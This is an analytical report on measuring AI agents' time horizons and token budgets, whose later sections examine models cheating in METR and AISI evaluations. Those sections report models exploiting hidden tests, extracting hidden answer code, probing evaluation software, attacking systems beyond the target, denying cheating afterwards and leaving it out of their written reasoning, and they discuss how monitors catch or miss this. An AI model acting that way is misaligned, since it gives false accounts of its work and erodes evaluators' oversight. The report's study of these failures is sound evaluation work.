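AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. That is a much faster rise than its exponent implies. With an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week of work would need only 40 times as many tokens as an hour of work, or 80 million in the example. The rule is a rough guide at best, although agents on MirrorCode have used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

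*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a lower exponent, 0.644 for GPT-5.4, on puzzles from a website where people solve mathematical problems by programming. It based human time on each puzzle's five fastest solvers. The study counted only the tokens the model generated and left out puzzles the model usually failed, so its result isn't directly comparable with AISI's. Human time accounted for only about half of the variation in token use, measured on a logarithmic scale.

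### Differences in scaffold

Two tests with the same token budget can give different results if their scaffolds use the tokens differently. A scaffold that returns every line of a long log to the model uses up the budget faster than one that returns only the error messages. Scaffolds can also differ in whether they allow web searches, when they compact the record and whether they encourage the agent to continue after a wrong answer.

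These differences can affect comparisons between models. For its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, Irregular ran the model in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, with web search and up to 1,000 tool calls. It had run the comparison models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, in its own scaffold. A difference between the scores could therefore come from the model, the scaffold or both.

GPT-5.3-Codex did not finish any of the long attack scenarios in that evaluation, but this is only weak evidence that no scaffold could have helped it finish one. Irregular had similarly written in its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex that finding that model's upper limit might require other scaffolds.

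McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold for every model, which makes such comparisons fairer, but the scaffold may still suit one developer's models better than another's. AISI and Irregular say they can't precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. With the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so the models account for at least part of the effect.

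### A fixed budget or a whole curve?

The best argument for a fixed token budget is that it keeps models comparable. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend matched budgets, but over a wide range instead of at a single low one.

This range can include the old fixed budget. An attempt capped at 50 million tokens also shows whether the agent had succeeded by 2.5 million, so the evaluator can continue an existing series and also report success rates at other budgets. This works only if agents behave the same way under both caps. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens might explore more at the start and do worse at 2.5 million than it would under the lower cap.

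A comparison with equal token budgets can still be unfair in some respects, because models differ in how much they write and what their tokens cost. In one group of tasks in *InfoOrgBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.2 points less than GPT-6.1 Sol but used about a fifth as many tokens. In another group, Sol scored 27.1 points more than Sonnet and used about four times as many tokens. The token counts came from different scaffolds, so they aren't exactly comparable, but a buyer might reasonably prefer Sonnet for the first group and Sol for the second.

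Cost is another argument for low token limits. In AISI's March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 per model. A government institute can afford this, but it is a lot for a group like Lyptus, which spent just over $73,000 on its whole study. AISI has suggested reducing the cost by repeating only the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stopping once the estimate is precise enough.

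A low-budget score can also be useful for estimating what somebody with little money could do. But most individuals can afford even a 50-million-token attempt, which costs $10, and AISI notes that using a larger budget requires no particular technical skill. A score capped at 2.5 million tokens is therefore a poor guide to the most an amateur attacker could do, let alone a government.

Irregular proposes measuring affordability by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises when agents use most of the extra tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the point where cost per success is lowest to choose a budget.

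The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an economical attacker would spend, but it can be far below the budget that shows a model's full ability. AISI gives a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If cost is proportional to the budget, each attempt at the larger budget costs 25 times as much and is six times as likely to succeed, so each success costs about four times as much. An evaluator who chose the smaller budget would miss most of what the model can do. The extra successes may also include tasks that short attempts can't solve, however many are run.

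For many published scores, readers can't judge how much the token budget or the number of allowed submissions affected the result. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, that gave results or methods for the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, and 28 did not specify how many answers the model could submit.

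## Which tasks get into the tests, and would others give the same trend?

Evaluators can test agents only on tasks they can package, grade and repeat. On such tasks, the best models' time horizons have doubled every few months in most of the fields researchers have examined. The horizons differ far more between fields than their growth rates do. In 2025, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating websites and desktop programs than for programming. Researchers have much less evidence about work that evaluators can't turn into tasks.

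### What a task needs to be

Evaluators normally need tasks that are self-contained, automatically checkable, safe to run, not yet solved by every model, and affordable to have people complete so that they can be timed. Replacing a company's old billing system is therefore unlikely to become a test task. A programmer might spend months on it, and she has to ask the accounts department what it needs, find out why an earlier attempt failed and persuade colleagues to put up with some disruption. It may take a year to learn whether her decisions were good.

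In a self-contained task, the instructions and files include everything the agent needs. Kwa and colleagues write that people and agents need far less background knowledge for their tasks than for typical work on a larger project. None of the tasks involves working with or competing against other agents, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Epoch AI points out that real tasks are bundled together and hard to separate. Failing to look for missing information also does less harm in self-contained tasks. In one of METR's tasks, models guessed the commands of an unfamiliar programming interface and read the manual only after getting errors, although the instructions had mentioned it.

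Evaluators who grade automatically tend to choose tasks whose results a program can verify. Agents can often run similar checks while they work and correct their mistakes. Two of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues found hardest for their length lacked this quick feedback. In both, the agent had to work out a hidden function, and each piece of information about it was hard to obtain. Developers can also use any automatically gradable task for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a program rewards correct results. To avoid overstating models' abilities, evaluators therefore have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the developers' own, and METR describes doing so as hard.

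For safety reasons, evaluators can't let an agent attempt some of the most realistic hacking tasks, such as sending fraudulent emails to real employees or breaking into a hospital. The agent instead attacks a simulation, which responds at once and can be restarted. AISI says its narrow suite covers only some of the abilities relevant to real attacks.

The cost of timing people also affects what the tasks are like. If one wrong step ruined an attempt, METR would pay for many hours of work without getting a completion time. Kwa and colleagues give this as one reason why very few of their tasks penalise single mistakes. This helps agents that try one thing after another until something works.

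Evaluators also choose tasks by difficulty. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. This keeps a suite useful, but it selects tasks on which the evaluator expects progress. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) raises the possibility that public benchmarks are selected in the same way, which would make measured progress faster than progress in general.

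METR's resampling draws only from tasks that have passed these filters, so its confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty about performance on the excluded tasks. Suppose tasks like those in the suite make up 60% of programming work of a given length, and a model succeeds at half of them. Its success rate across all such work could be from 30% to 70%, depending on how it does on the other 40%. Adding more tasks of the same kinds would narrow the published interval but not this range.

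METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results and says its confidence intervals account for it. They do for other tasks of the same general kind, but resampling the existing tasks can't account for kinds of work missing from the set, such as work on a billing system used by an accounts department.

### From METR's first suite to its second

Even a modest change of tasks can alter the trend. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because the new suite lowered the time horizons of older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and raised those of newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5).

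The 73 tasks that METR added had all passed its quality checks and came from HCAST, which had already supplied most of the first suite. The 15 tasks METR removed generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes. Tasks from a different source could shift the trend further.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this agreement is weaker than it looks. The interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks in the second suite were also in the first.

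At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran some models on the same tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. The table gives the models' 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
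| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The results for o3 support this. The new tasks raised its horizon by 23% with Vivaria and by about half with Inspect, while the change of software made little difference on the new tasks. The first version of GPT-4 is even clearer evidence, because its horizon fell by 35% and the software can't have caused that. METR tested it on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew it.

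The software may still have affected the trend. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 31 times as long as GPT-4o's with Vivaria and 45 times as long with Inspect, a difference of half a doubling. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them. But the estimates are noisy, and five models are too few to show how much of the faster trend came from the software.

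For its update, METR mainly measured the same models again with different tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* treats the faster estimates as the update's most important news, and its readers could easily conclude that AI progress had sped up that month. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not rerun the earliest models.

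The choice of tasks matters partly because models don't improve evenly. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, and an evaluator who happened to choose more of those tasks would measure slower progress. But some of these declines may be due to chance. If two models each get five attempts at a task, with a 50% chance of solving it each time, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time.

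### Horizons in other subjects

For its cross-domain study, METR chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find scores for many models. It ran almost no new tests. In 2025, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on scientific questions, competition mathematics and programming. These horizons doubled every two to six months.

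Agents operating websites and desktop programs improved at a similar rate but were about two years behind. Their horizons were so short partly because of inaccurate mouse clicks, which the benchmark's creators blamed for 75% of the failures they examined on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, although METR used a different method for it. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the subjects.

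These estimates are rougher than those in METR's own series. For some benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. So it assumed the average slope from its own tasks, about 0.6, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

This works well only when a model scores near the middle of a benchmark's range. Suppose half the tasks take people 5 minutes and the rest take 60 minutes. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of 17 minutes whatever the slope, because 17 minutes is halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. If a model scores 90%, the assumed slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 6 hours, but if the true slope is 0.3, the horizon is 60 hours. METR warns of large errors when a horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

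The study also leaves out benchmarks on which longer tasks are barely harder for models. On a video-understanding test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this gradual decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which isn't a useful measure of ability. The similar growth rates therefore come only from subjects where a time horizon is meaningful.

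That limit can apply even within programming. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs, whose prices should be a fair guide to how much work they take. Yet OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs, and one of the main developers of METR's method wrote in 2026 that he still didn't know why.

#### The level and the rate

Estimates of time horizons often differ much more in level than in growth rate. Peters found a six-minute horizon for hacking, about a tenth of METR's figure for software, but his doubling time of five months was close to METR's seven.

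The same happens on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. When language models estimate how long its 17 tasks would take a person, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and horizons double every 4.8 months. Rescaling these estimates to match one person's predictions for three of the tasks makes the horizons three to eight times shorter but lengthens the doubling time only slightly, to 5.7 months. Neither version uses measured human times, so both are weak evidence of how long the horizons are.

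A reanalysis of METR's data also changes the level of the time horizons more than their growth rate. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. This lowers the horizons, because difficult tasks reduce them more than easy tasks raise them. The doubling time is about 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate.

Forecasts depend mainly on how fast the horizon grows. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, assumed it would double every 218 days, and calculated that models would reach month-long tasks 4.8 years after o1's release. Reaching them would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years longer if the horizon doubled half as fast. A company deciding what to delegate to a model today, however, needs to know the current horizon, and a tenfold error in that would matter a great deal.

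#### Does the method produce the trend by itself?

*How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, argues that steady exponential growth follows almost automatically from METR's logistic curve, especially as developers try to improve on the kinds of task METR uses. This is partly right. If a suite's tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from two seconds to eight hours, they would cover about 14 doublings. Solving another 10% of the tasks would lengthen a model's horizon by about 1.4 doublings, a factor of 2.6, so a steady rise in the average score would appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

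METR's cross-domain study confirms that a time horizon adds little information to the average score and the task lengths. When METR recalculated horizons on its own tasks from overall scores alone, the results were usually within 25% of the originals. But the method doesn't guarantee that the average score will rise steadily. If models had stopped solving new tasks in 2024, their horizons would have stopped growing too. The exponential trend is therefore a real result about these tasks, but it depends on which task lengths the evaluators included.

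### Whose working time is it?

Many of the human times are estimates. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its tasks, and METR has timed them on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR's contractors, whom it calls baseliners, have about five years' professional experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are new to the tasks, some of which are only loosely related to their speciality.

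Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Overall, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection.

People who know the code are much faster. METR gave its contractors several real problems from one of its own repositories and compared their times with those of the programmers who maintain it. Three problems that took a maintainer 5 minutes took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes.

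The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For example, models failed in all of about 30 attempts to add simple comments to ten files. That is surprising for a task that took a maintainer five minutes, but less so for one that took a contractor an hour and a half. The comparison covers only a handful of problems and three models from 2024, but it suggests that a time horizon is closer to a newcomer's working time than to an experienced employee's. If contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on long tasks, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time.

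#### The people who gave up

METR's human times can also be too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Suppose six people try a task and three finish, in two, three and four hours. The task's time would be 2.9 hours, the geometric mean of those three, even though the other half of the group gave up.

On HCAST, 286 of about 460 human attempts succeeded, and on long tasks the success rate was often below 50%. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* casts doubt on the recorded times for this reason. Contractors could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. If a task typically takes 12 hours, only unusually fast people will finish in time to be counted.

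METR left out failed human attempts because many had causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom or missing expertise. It acknowledges that the estimated task lengths would increase if it counted a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X. In the cross-domain study, it made a simpler correction for OSWorld, dividing the human times by people's success rate of 72%.

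Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, but their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half. METR considers this artificially low because its payments encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. Still, it shows that a model with a 12-hour horizon more than matches a typical contractor given 12 hours, since that contractor might fail more than half the time.

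Unfamiliarity with the code makes the human times too long, which makes models look better, while leaving out failed attempts makes the times too short. Nobody has measured both effects on the same tasks, so it's unclear which is larger for the suite as a whole.

### The case against the METR graph

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these human times are too low in quality to support any meaningful conclusion. METR recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts and had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid participants $50 to $100 an hour, so they could earn more by working slowly.

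The small and unrepresentative sample is a serious weakness, especially for generalising to all programmers. The objection to hourly pay is weaker, because METR also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Witkin considers the speed bonus too unlikely to matter, but with about three successful people per task, each had roughly a one-in-three chance of winning it.

Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times. METR confirmed in March 2026 that its model does not include these errors.

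Witkin also argues that many of the tasks may have been in the models' training data. He matched 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's first suite to their published descriptions. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. When METR removed the tasks it counts as public, most models' horizons hardly changed, which suggests that memorisation is not the main cause of the trend. However, METR counts only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in its second suite as public, so it may not have removed all the tasks that worry Witkin.

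#### Could better human times flatten the trend?

A common reply to Witkin is that inaccurate human completion times shift the whole graph up or down without changing its slope. He answers that the errors are probably uneven. Very short tasks take almost everyone the same time, but a specialist might finish a long task much faster than METR's contractors. Correcting the times for long tasks would then shorten the latest models' time horizons most and slow the measured growth.

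METR did not comment on his article before publication, but a note by one of the method's main authors addresses the same problem. Random errors in the human times had little effect on the trend. The note also argues that even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much, because METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

A rough calculation supports this for the original trend. The horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. If o3's true horizon were 11 minutes, a tenfold error, the horizon would still have doubled 8.4 times, and the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 290.

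The reply is weaker for recent models, because their horizons cover a smaller range. Horizons doubled every 4.7 months between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If Opus 4.6's horizon were really 72 minutes and GPT-4's figure were correct, the doubling time would be 8.4 months, so growth would still be exponential but much slower.

The available evidence doesn't suggest the errors work this way, at least on short tasks. Contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as maintainers on the five-minute problems but less than six times as long on the 20-minute one. This makes sense because everyone has to read the instructions and learn the code once, however long the task is. Using the maintainers' times would therefore shorten easy tasks more than hard ones and make progress look faster.

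Kwa and colleagues found such an effect on SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. For models from 2024, horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. Four tasks that the annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. These low estimates made the weaker models' horizons very short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks.

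Witkin is therefore right that uneven errors in human times can change the measured rate. Here they change it by a factor of two, but in the opposite direction to the one he predicts. For tasks of eight hours or more, there are too few measured times to tell who is right, and those tasks have the most influence on the latest horizons.

Other benchmarks don't settle the matter either. In a comment at Transformer, which published his article, Witkin objects that the cross-domain study has many of the same faults, since annotators guessed many of its times. METR acknowledges this. For competition mathematics, for example, it started from a three-hour exam with 15 questions and assumed that the longest question took five times as long as the shortest. The agreement between subjects is still useful, because many different guesses are unlikely to produce rapid growth by accident, but it can't show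 that the rate is exactly right.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested whether their tasks were too tidy by scoring them on 16 kinds of "messiness". A task gets a point if, for example, it comes from real life, involves a resource that the agent can use up, or requires real-time coordination. HCAST and RE-Bench tasks scored 3.2 points on average, and none scored more than 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

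Agents did worse on messier tasks, with each extra point of messiness lowering the success rate by about 8 percentage points from what the task's length would predict. This may overstate the effect of messiness in general, because the researchers chose which features to count partly by what they thought would be difficult for the models of the time.

Progress was about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. This is METR's best evidence that its trend extends beyond the tidiest work.

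Witkin thinks METR's headline should have been the result for the messier half of the tasks, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. But messy tasks also tend to be long, which partly explains the low success rate. On messy tasks shorter than an hour, the best models' success rate rose by 40 percentage points, so it must have reached at least 40%. The lower score on messy tasks is a good reason to doubt that METR's horizons apply to messier work, but it isn't evidence of slower progress.

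The more serious limitation is that the tasks differ little in messiness. No task in the suite scores as high as 9 points, so extending the same rule that far is unreliable. Going from the average of 3.2 points to 9 would lower a success rate by 47 percentage points, for example from 50% to 3%. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically and involved no other agents, so the comparison can't show how quickly models are improving at work like replacing the billing system.

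## What does cheating do to a score?

In June 2026, METR calculated three 50% time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs: about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

### What counts as cheating

METR defines cheating as behaviour that improves a model's result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines it as an action that takes an unintended shortcut to the goal and either falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. AISI adds that calling an action cheating does not necessarily mean the model intended to deceive.

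AISI's definition also covers failed attempts to cheat. Suppose the agent attacking the booking site isn't allowed to look for published solutions. It searches the internet for one anyway, finds nothing, and then gets the flag through the faulty search box. This run includes an attempt to cheat, but the flag is still evidence of hacking skill. An attempt inflates a score only if it succeeds and the evaluator doesn't notice.

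An unintended solution isn't always cheating. An agent that gets the flag through a second flaw in the booking site, one the evaluator didn't know about, has completed the task legitimately. But if it breaks into the computer that runs the test and reads the flag there, it has attacked something other than its target. AISI counted the runs on Zero Energy as successes even though a router mistake let the models skip a stage, because the mistake was in the network under attack. Cheating is harder to tell apart from a legitimate solution in hacking than in programming, because a hacking agent is supposed to exploit faults.

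A model that recalls a published solution from its training breaks no rule, so neither definition covers it, but its score still overstates its skill in much the same way.

In AISI's hacking tests, models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Some tried more than one of these in a single run. In METR's programming tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

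### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran Sol on its second task suite, which it had also used for Claude Opus 4.6. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The table shows how the horizon changes depending on how the runs with cheating are treated.

| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
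| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At the average rate since GPT-4, one doubling every 4.7 months, that is more than 21 months of progress.

Counting cheating as failure fairly records what the model achieved within the rules. Using that score to estimate the model's ability, though, assumes that it would have failed without cheating. A model may cheat on a task it could have solved, which would make the 11.3-hour estimate too low. Any cheating that METR's reviewers missed would make the estimate too high.

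Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have honestly solved every task it cheated on, or that the shortcut took as much skill as the task. This is rarely plausible for long tasks. An agent that finds the answer to a 20-hour programming task in a badly protected file has shown that it can find files, and perhaps that it is good at getting past protections, but not that it can do the programming.

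Leaving out the runs in which a model cheated assumes that it would have succeeded in them as often as it did in its honest runs. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, most of the discarded runs would have failed, and the remaining runs overstate the model's ability. METR's *Progress Report* of June 2026 suggests that this happens. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to complete it.

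An example shows why the three rules give such different horizons. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that are each 12 hours long. It succeeds honestly in 8, fails honestly in 4 and cheats to pass the remaining 8. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator leaves those runs out and 80% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.41, as in the earlier examples, these rates correspond to horizons of 6, 39 and 125 hours. Counting cheating as success instead of failure therefore doubles the success rate but makes the horizon about 20 times as long.

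Leaving runs out can also remove whole tasks. METR normally runs a model six times on each task, and if the model cheats every time, no data remain for that task. METR reports that this left it without data for several informative long tasks. Sol presumably solves most short tasks, so its results on the longest ones largely determine where the curve falls to 50%, and the suite has only five tasks of at least 16 hours. Without some of these, it is hard to tell a strong model from an enormously strong one. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Its upper end is almost 900 times its lower end, while METR's intervals have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction.

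METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Two are far above 16 hours, beyond which METR calls its suite unreliable. The third, 11.3 hours, is below that limit, but its interval extends well above it. This estimate also depends on METR having found the cheating, and it assumes that the model would have failed without cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, but the evidence is too weak to support that ranking.

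To judge the risk, METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. This conclusion is reasonable but less independent than a measurement would have been. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and a long-term trend can't show whether a new model has departed from it.

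An evaluator could also close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. The new runs would show whether the model can solve the tasks without cheating, so the evaluator wouldn't have to assume what it would have done. But each repair takes time, and a capable model may find another loophole. METR says an evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks, partly because tasks need fixing and runs need restarting.

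### The same split in earlier models

METR looks for suspect runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to score again.

In the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor built on GPT-5 examined 385 runs and flagged 27. METR's reviewers decided that 14 of those were real cheating and marked them as failures. Almost half of the flags were therefore wrong, so an evaluator can't simply fail every flagged run. In a separate test, the monitor caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models, though it might do worse on new kinds of cheating.

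Those 14 runs were less than 4% of the total, but re-scoring them lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The upper end of the interval fell from 10 hours to 6. METR said the difference would not have changed its conclusions about risk.

A weaker source reports a similar gap for GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives a score of 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. The article is labelled "AI-Generated" and attributes the figures to an unnamed observer. METR did add GPT-5.4 to its series on 10 April 2026.

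| Model | Cheating fails | Cheating succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 45 minutes | 3 hours 48 minutes | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (second-hand) | 5.7 hours | about 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | more than 270 hours | at least 24 |

The ratio can grow even if the number of disputed runs stays the same, because each extra success lengthens a model's horizon by more as the model approaches the limit of the suite. The table covers only one developer's models, and cheating may have less effect on the horizons of other developers' models.

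According to METR, agents hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes the same percentage. If a model appears to solve 60% of 12-hour tasks and 16% of those successes are cheating, counting them as failures lowers its success rate to about 50%. On the curve with a slope of 0.41, its horizon falls from 24 hours to 12.

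### How often do models try?

In its July study, AISI used a language model to search the records of its hacking tests for attempts to cheat. All five models tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
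| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance alone could shift a rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so the ranking of models with similar rates is unreliable. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. Mythos Preview, one of the best models at hacking, had the lowest rate, while GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than its two successors. These results count against the idea that cheating simply increases as models improve, but five models from two developers are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

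AISI treats the percentages as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and tested it on cheating that people had identified. The true rates are probably higher than the published ones, but some false positives may remain in the published rates and inflate them.

These are rates of attempted cheating, although The Decoder writes that the models "cheated" in those shares of runs, so it would be a mistake to subtract 14 points from GPT-5.4's score on AISI's tasks. AISI says that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. Crude cheating is therefore unlikely to explain the large gains on its narrow suite. But reviewers could have missed subtler cheating, because a long run may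 contain hundreds of commands and a shortcut can look like ordinary hacking.

#### Asking the model

Evaluators could avoid much of this work if models reported their own cheating. When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules.

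The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because it controls how much it writes before each step. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorised action. In other cases, models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

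METR is more optimistic about monitoring models' reasoning. It found that the most advanced models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so monitoring would probably work. The two findings are compatible if a long, complicated deception needs written planning but a single forbidden command does not. The single command matters more for test scores because it can be enough to reveal an answer.

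A fall in detected cheating could mean that a model cheats less, or that reviewers now miss some of its cheating and count it as success. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of it. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

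### Instructions, broken tasks and training

METR believes that the wording of a task and the prompts in the scaffold can influence how often a model cheats. According to Transformer, OpenAI's own report on Sol attributes the model's behaviour to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to reading users' instructions too permissively, which fits METR's view. A model that treats everything not forbidden as allowed should cheat less if the evaluator forbids more, but stricter wording can't stop a model that knowingly breaks rules.

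Two evaluators can find different cheating rates for the same model. METR detected a higher rate in Sol than in any other model it had tested with the same type of scaffold, but AISI found a higher rate in GPT-5.4 than in Sol. The tasks and instructions differed, and METR may have tested GPT-5.4 with a different scaffold, so neither result gives a general rate for either model.

Cheating may be much rarer in ordinary use. Transformer reports that OpenAI tested Sol on real coding tasks from its employees, and that in about 1 in 400 tasks the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This is a different category from cheating, and everyday tasks may be easier than the tests or offer fewer shortcuts, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the rate of cheating in tests.

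Broken tasks encourage cheating because they leave no honest way to succeed. AISI once accidentally set up a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Cheating undetected on an impossible task also earns a model full marks, when following the rules would earn it zero. This adds to the problem of faulty unit tests in public programming benchmarks, because those tests can give a model a reason to look for the expected answer.

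Reinforcement learning can also encourage cheating, because the program that grades the model's practice may reward a shortcut as if it were a real solution. Phan, Yang and colleagues point out in *CheatBench* (2026) that high rewards don't always reflect the work users intended. Their benchmark combines difficult assignments with opportunities to cheat in programming, mathematical research, office work and visual tasks. A test designed to measure cheating can compare models more fairly than capability tests can, because the opportunities to cheat in capability tests depend on the evaluator's mistakes.

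AISI attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them, including the training meant to make them follow intentions and rules. The higher rates of all three OpenAI models fit this explanation, but the two companies' models differ in many other ways. AISI considers better training a more fundamental remedy than monitoring, but warns that it may not be easy, because evaluators were already reporting such behaviour more than a year earlier.

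### When the test reached real people

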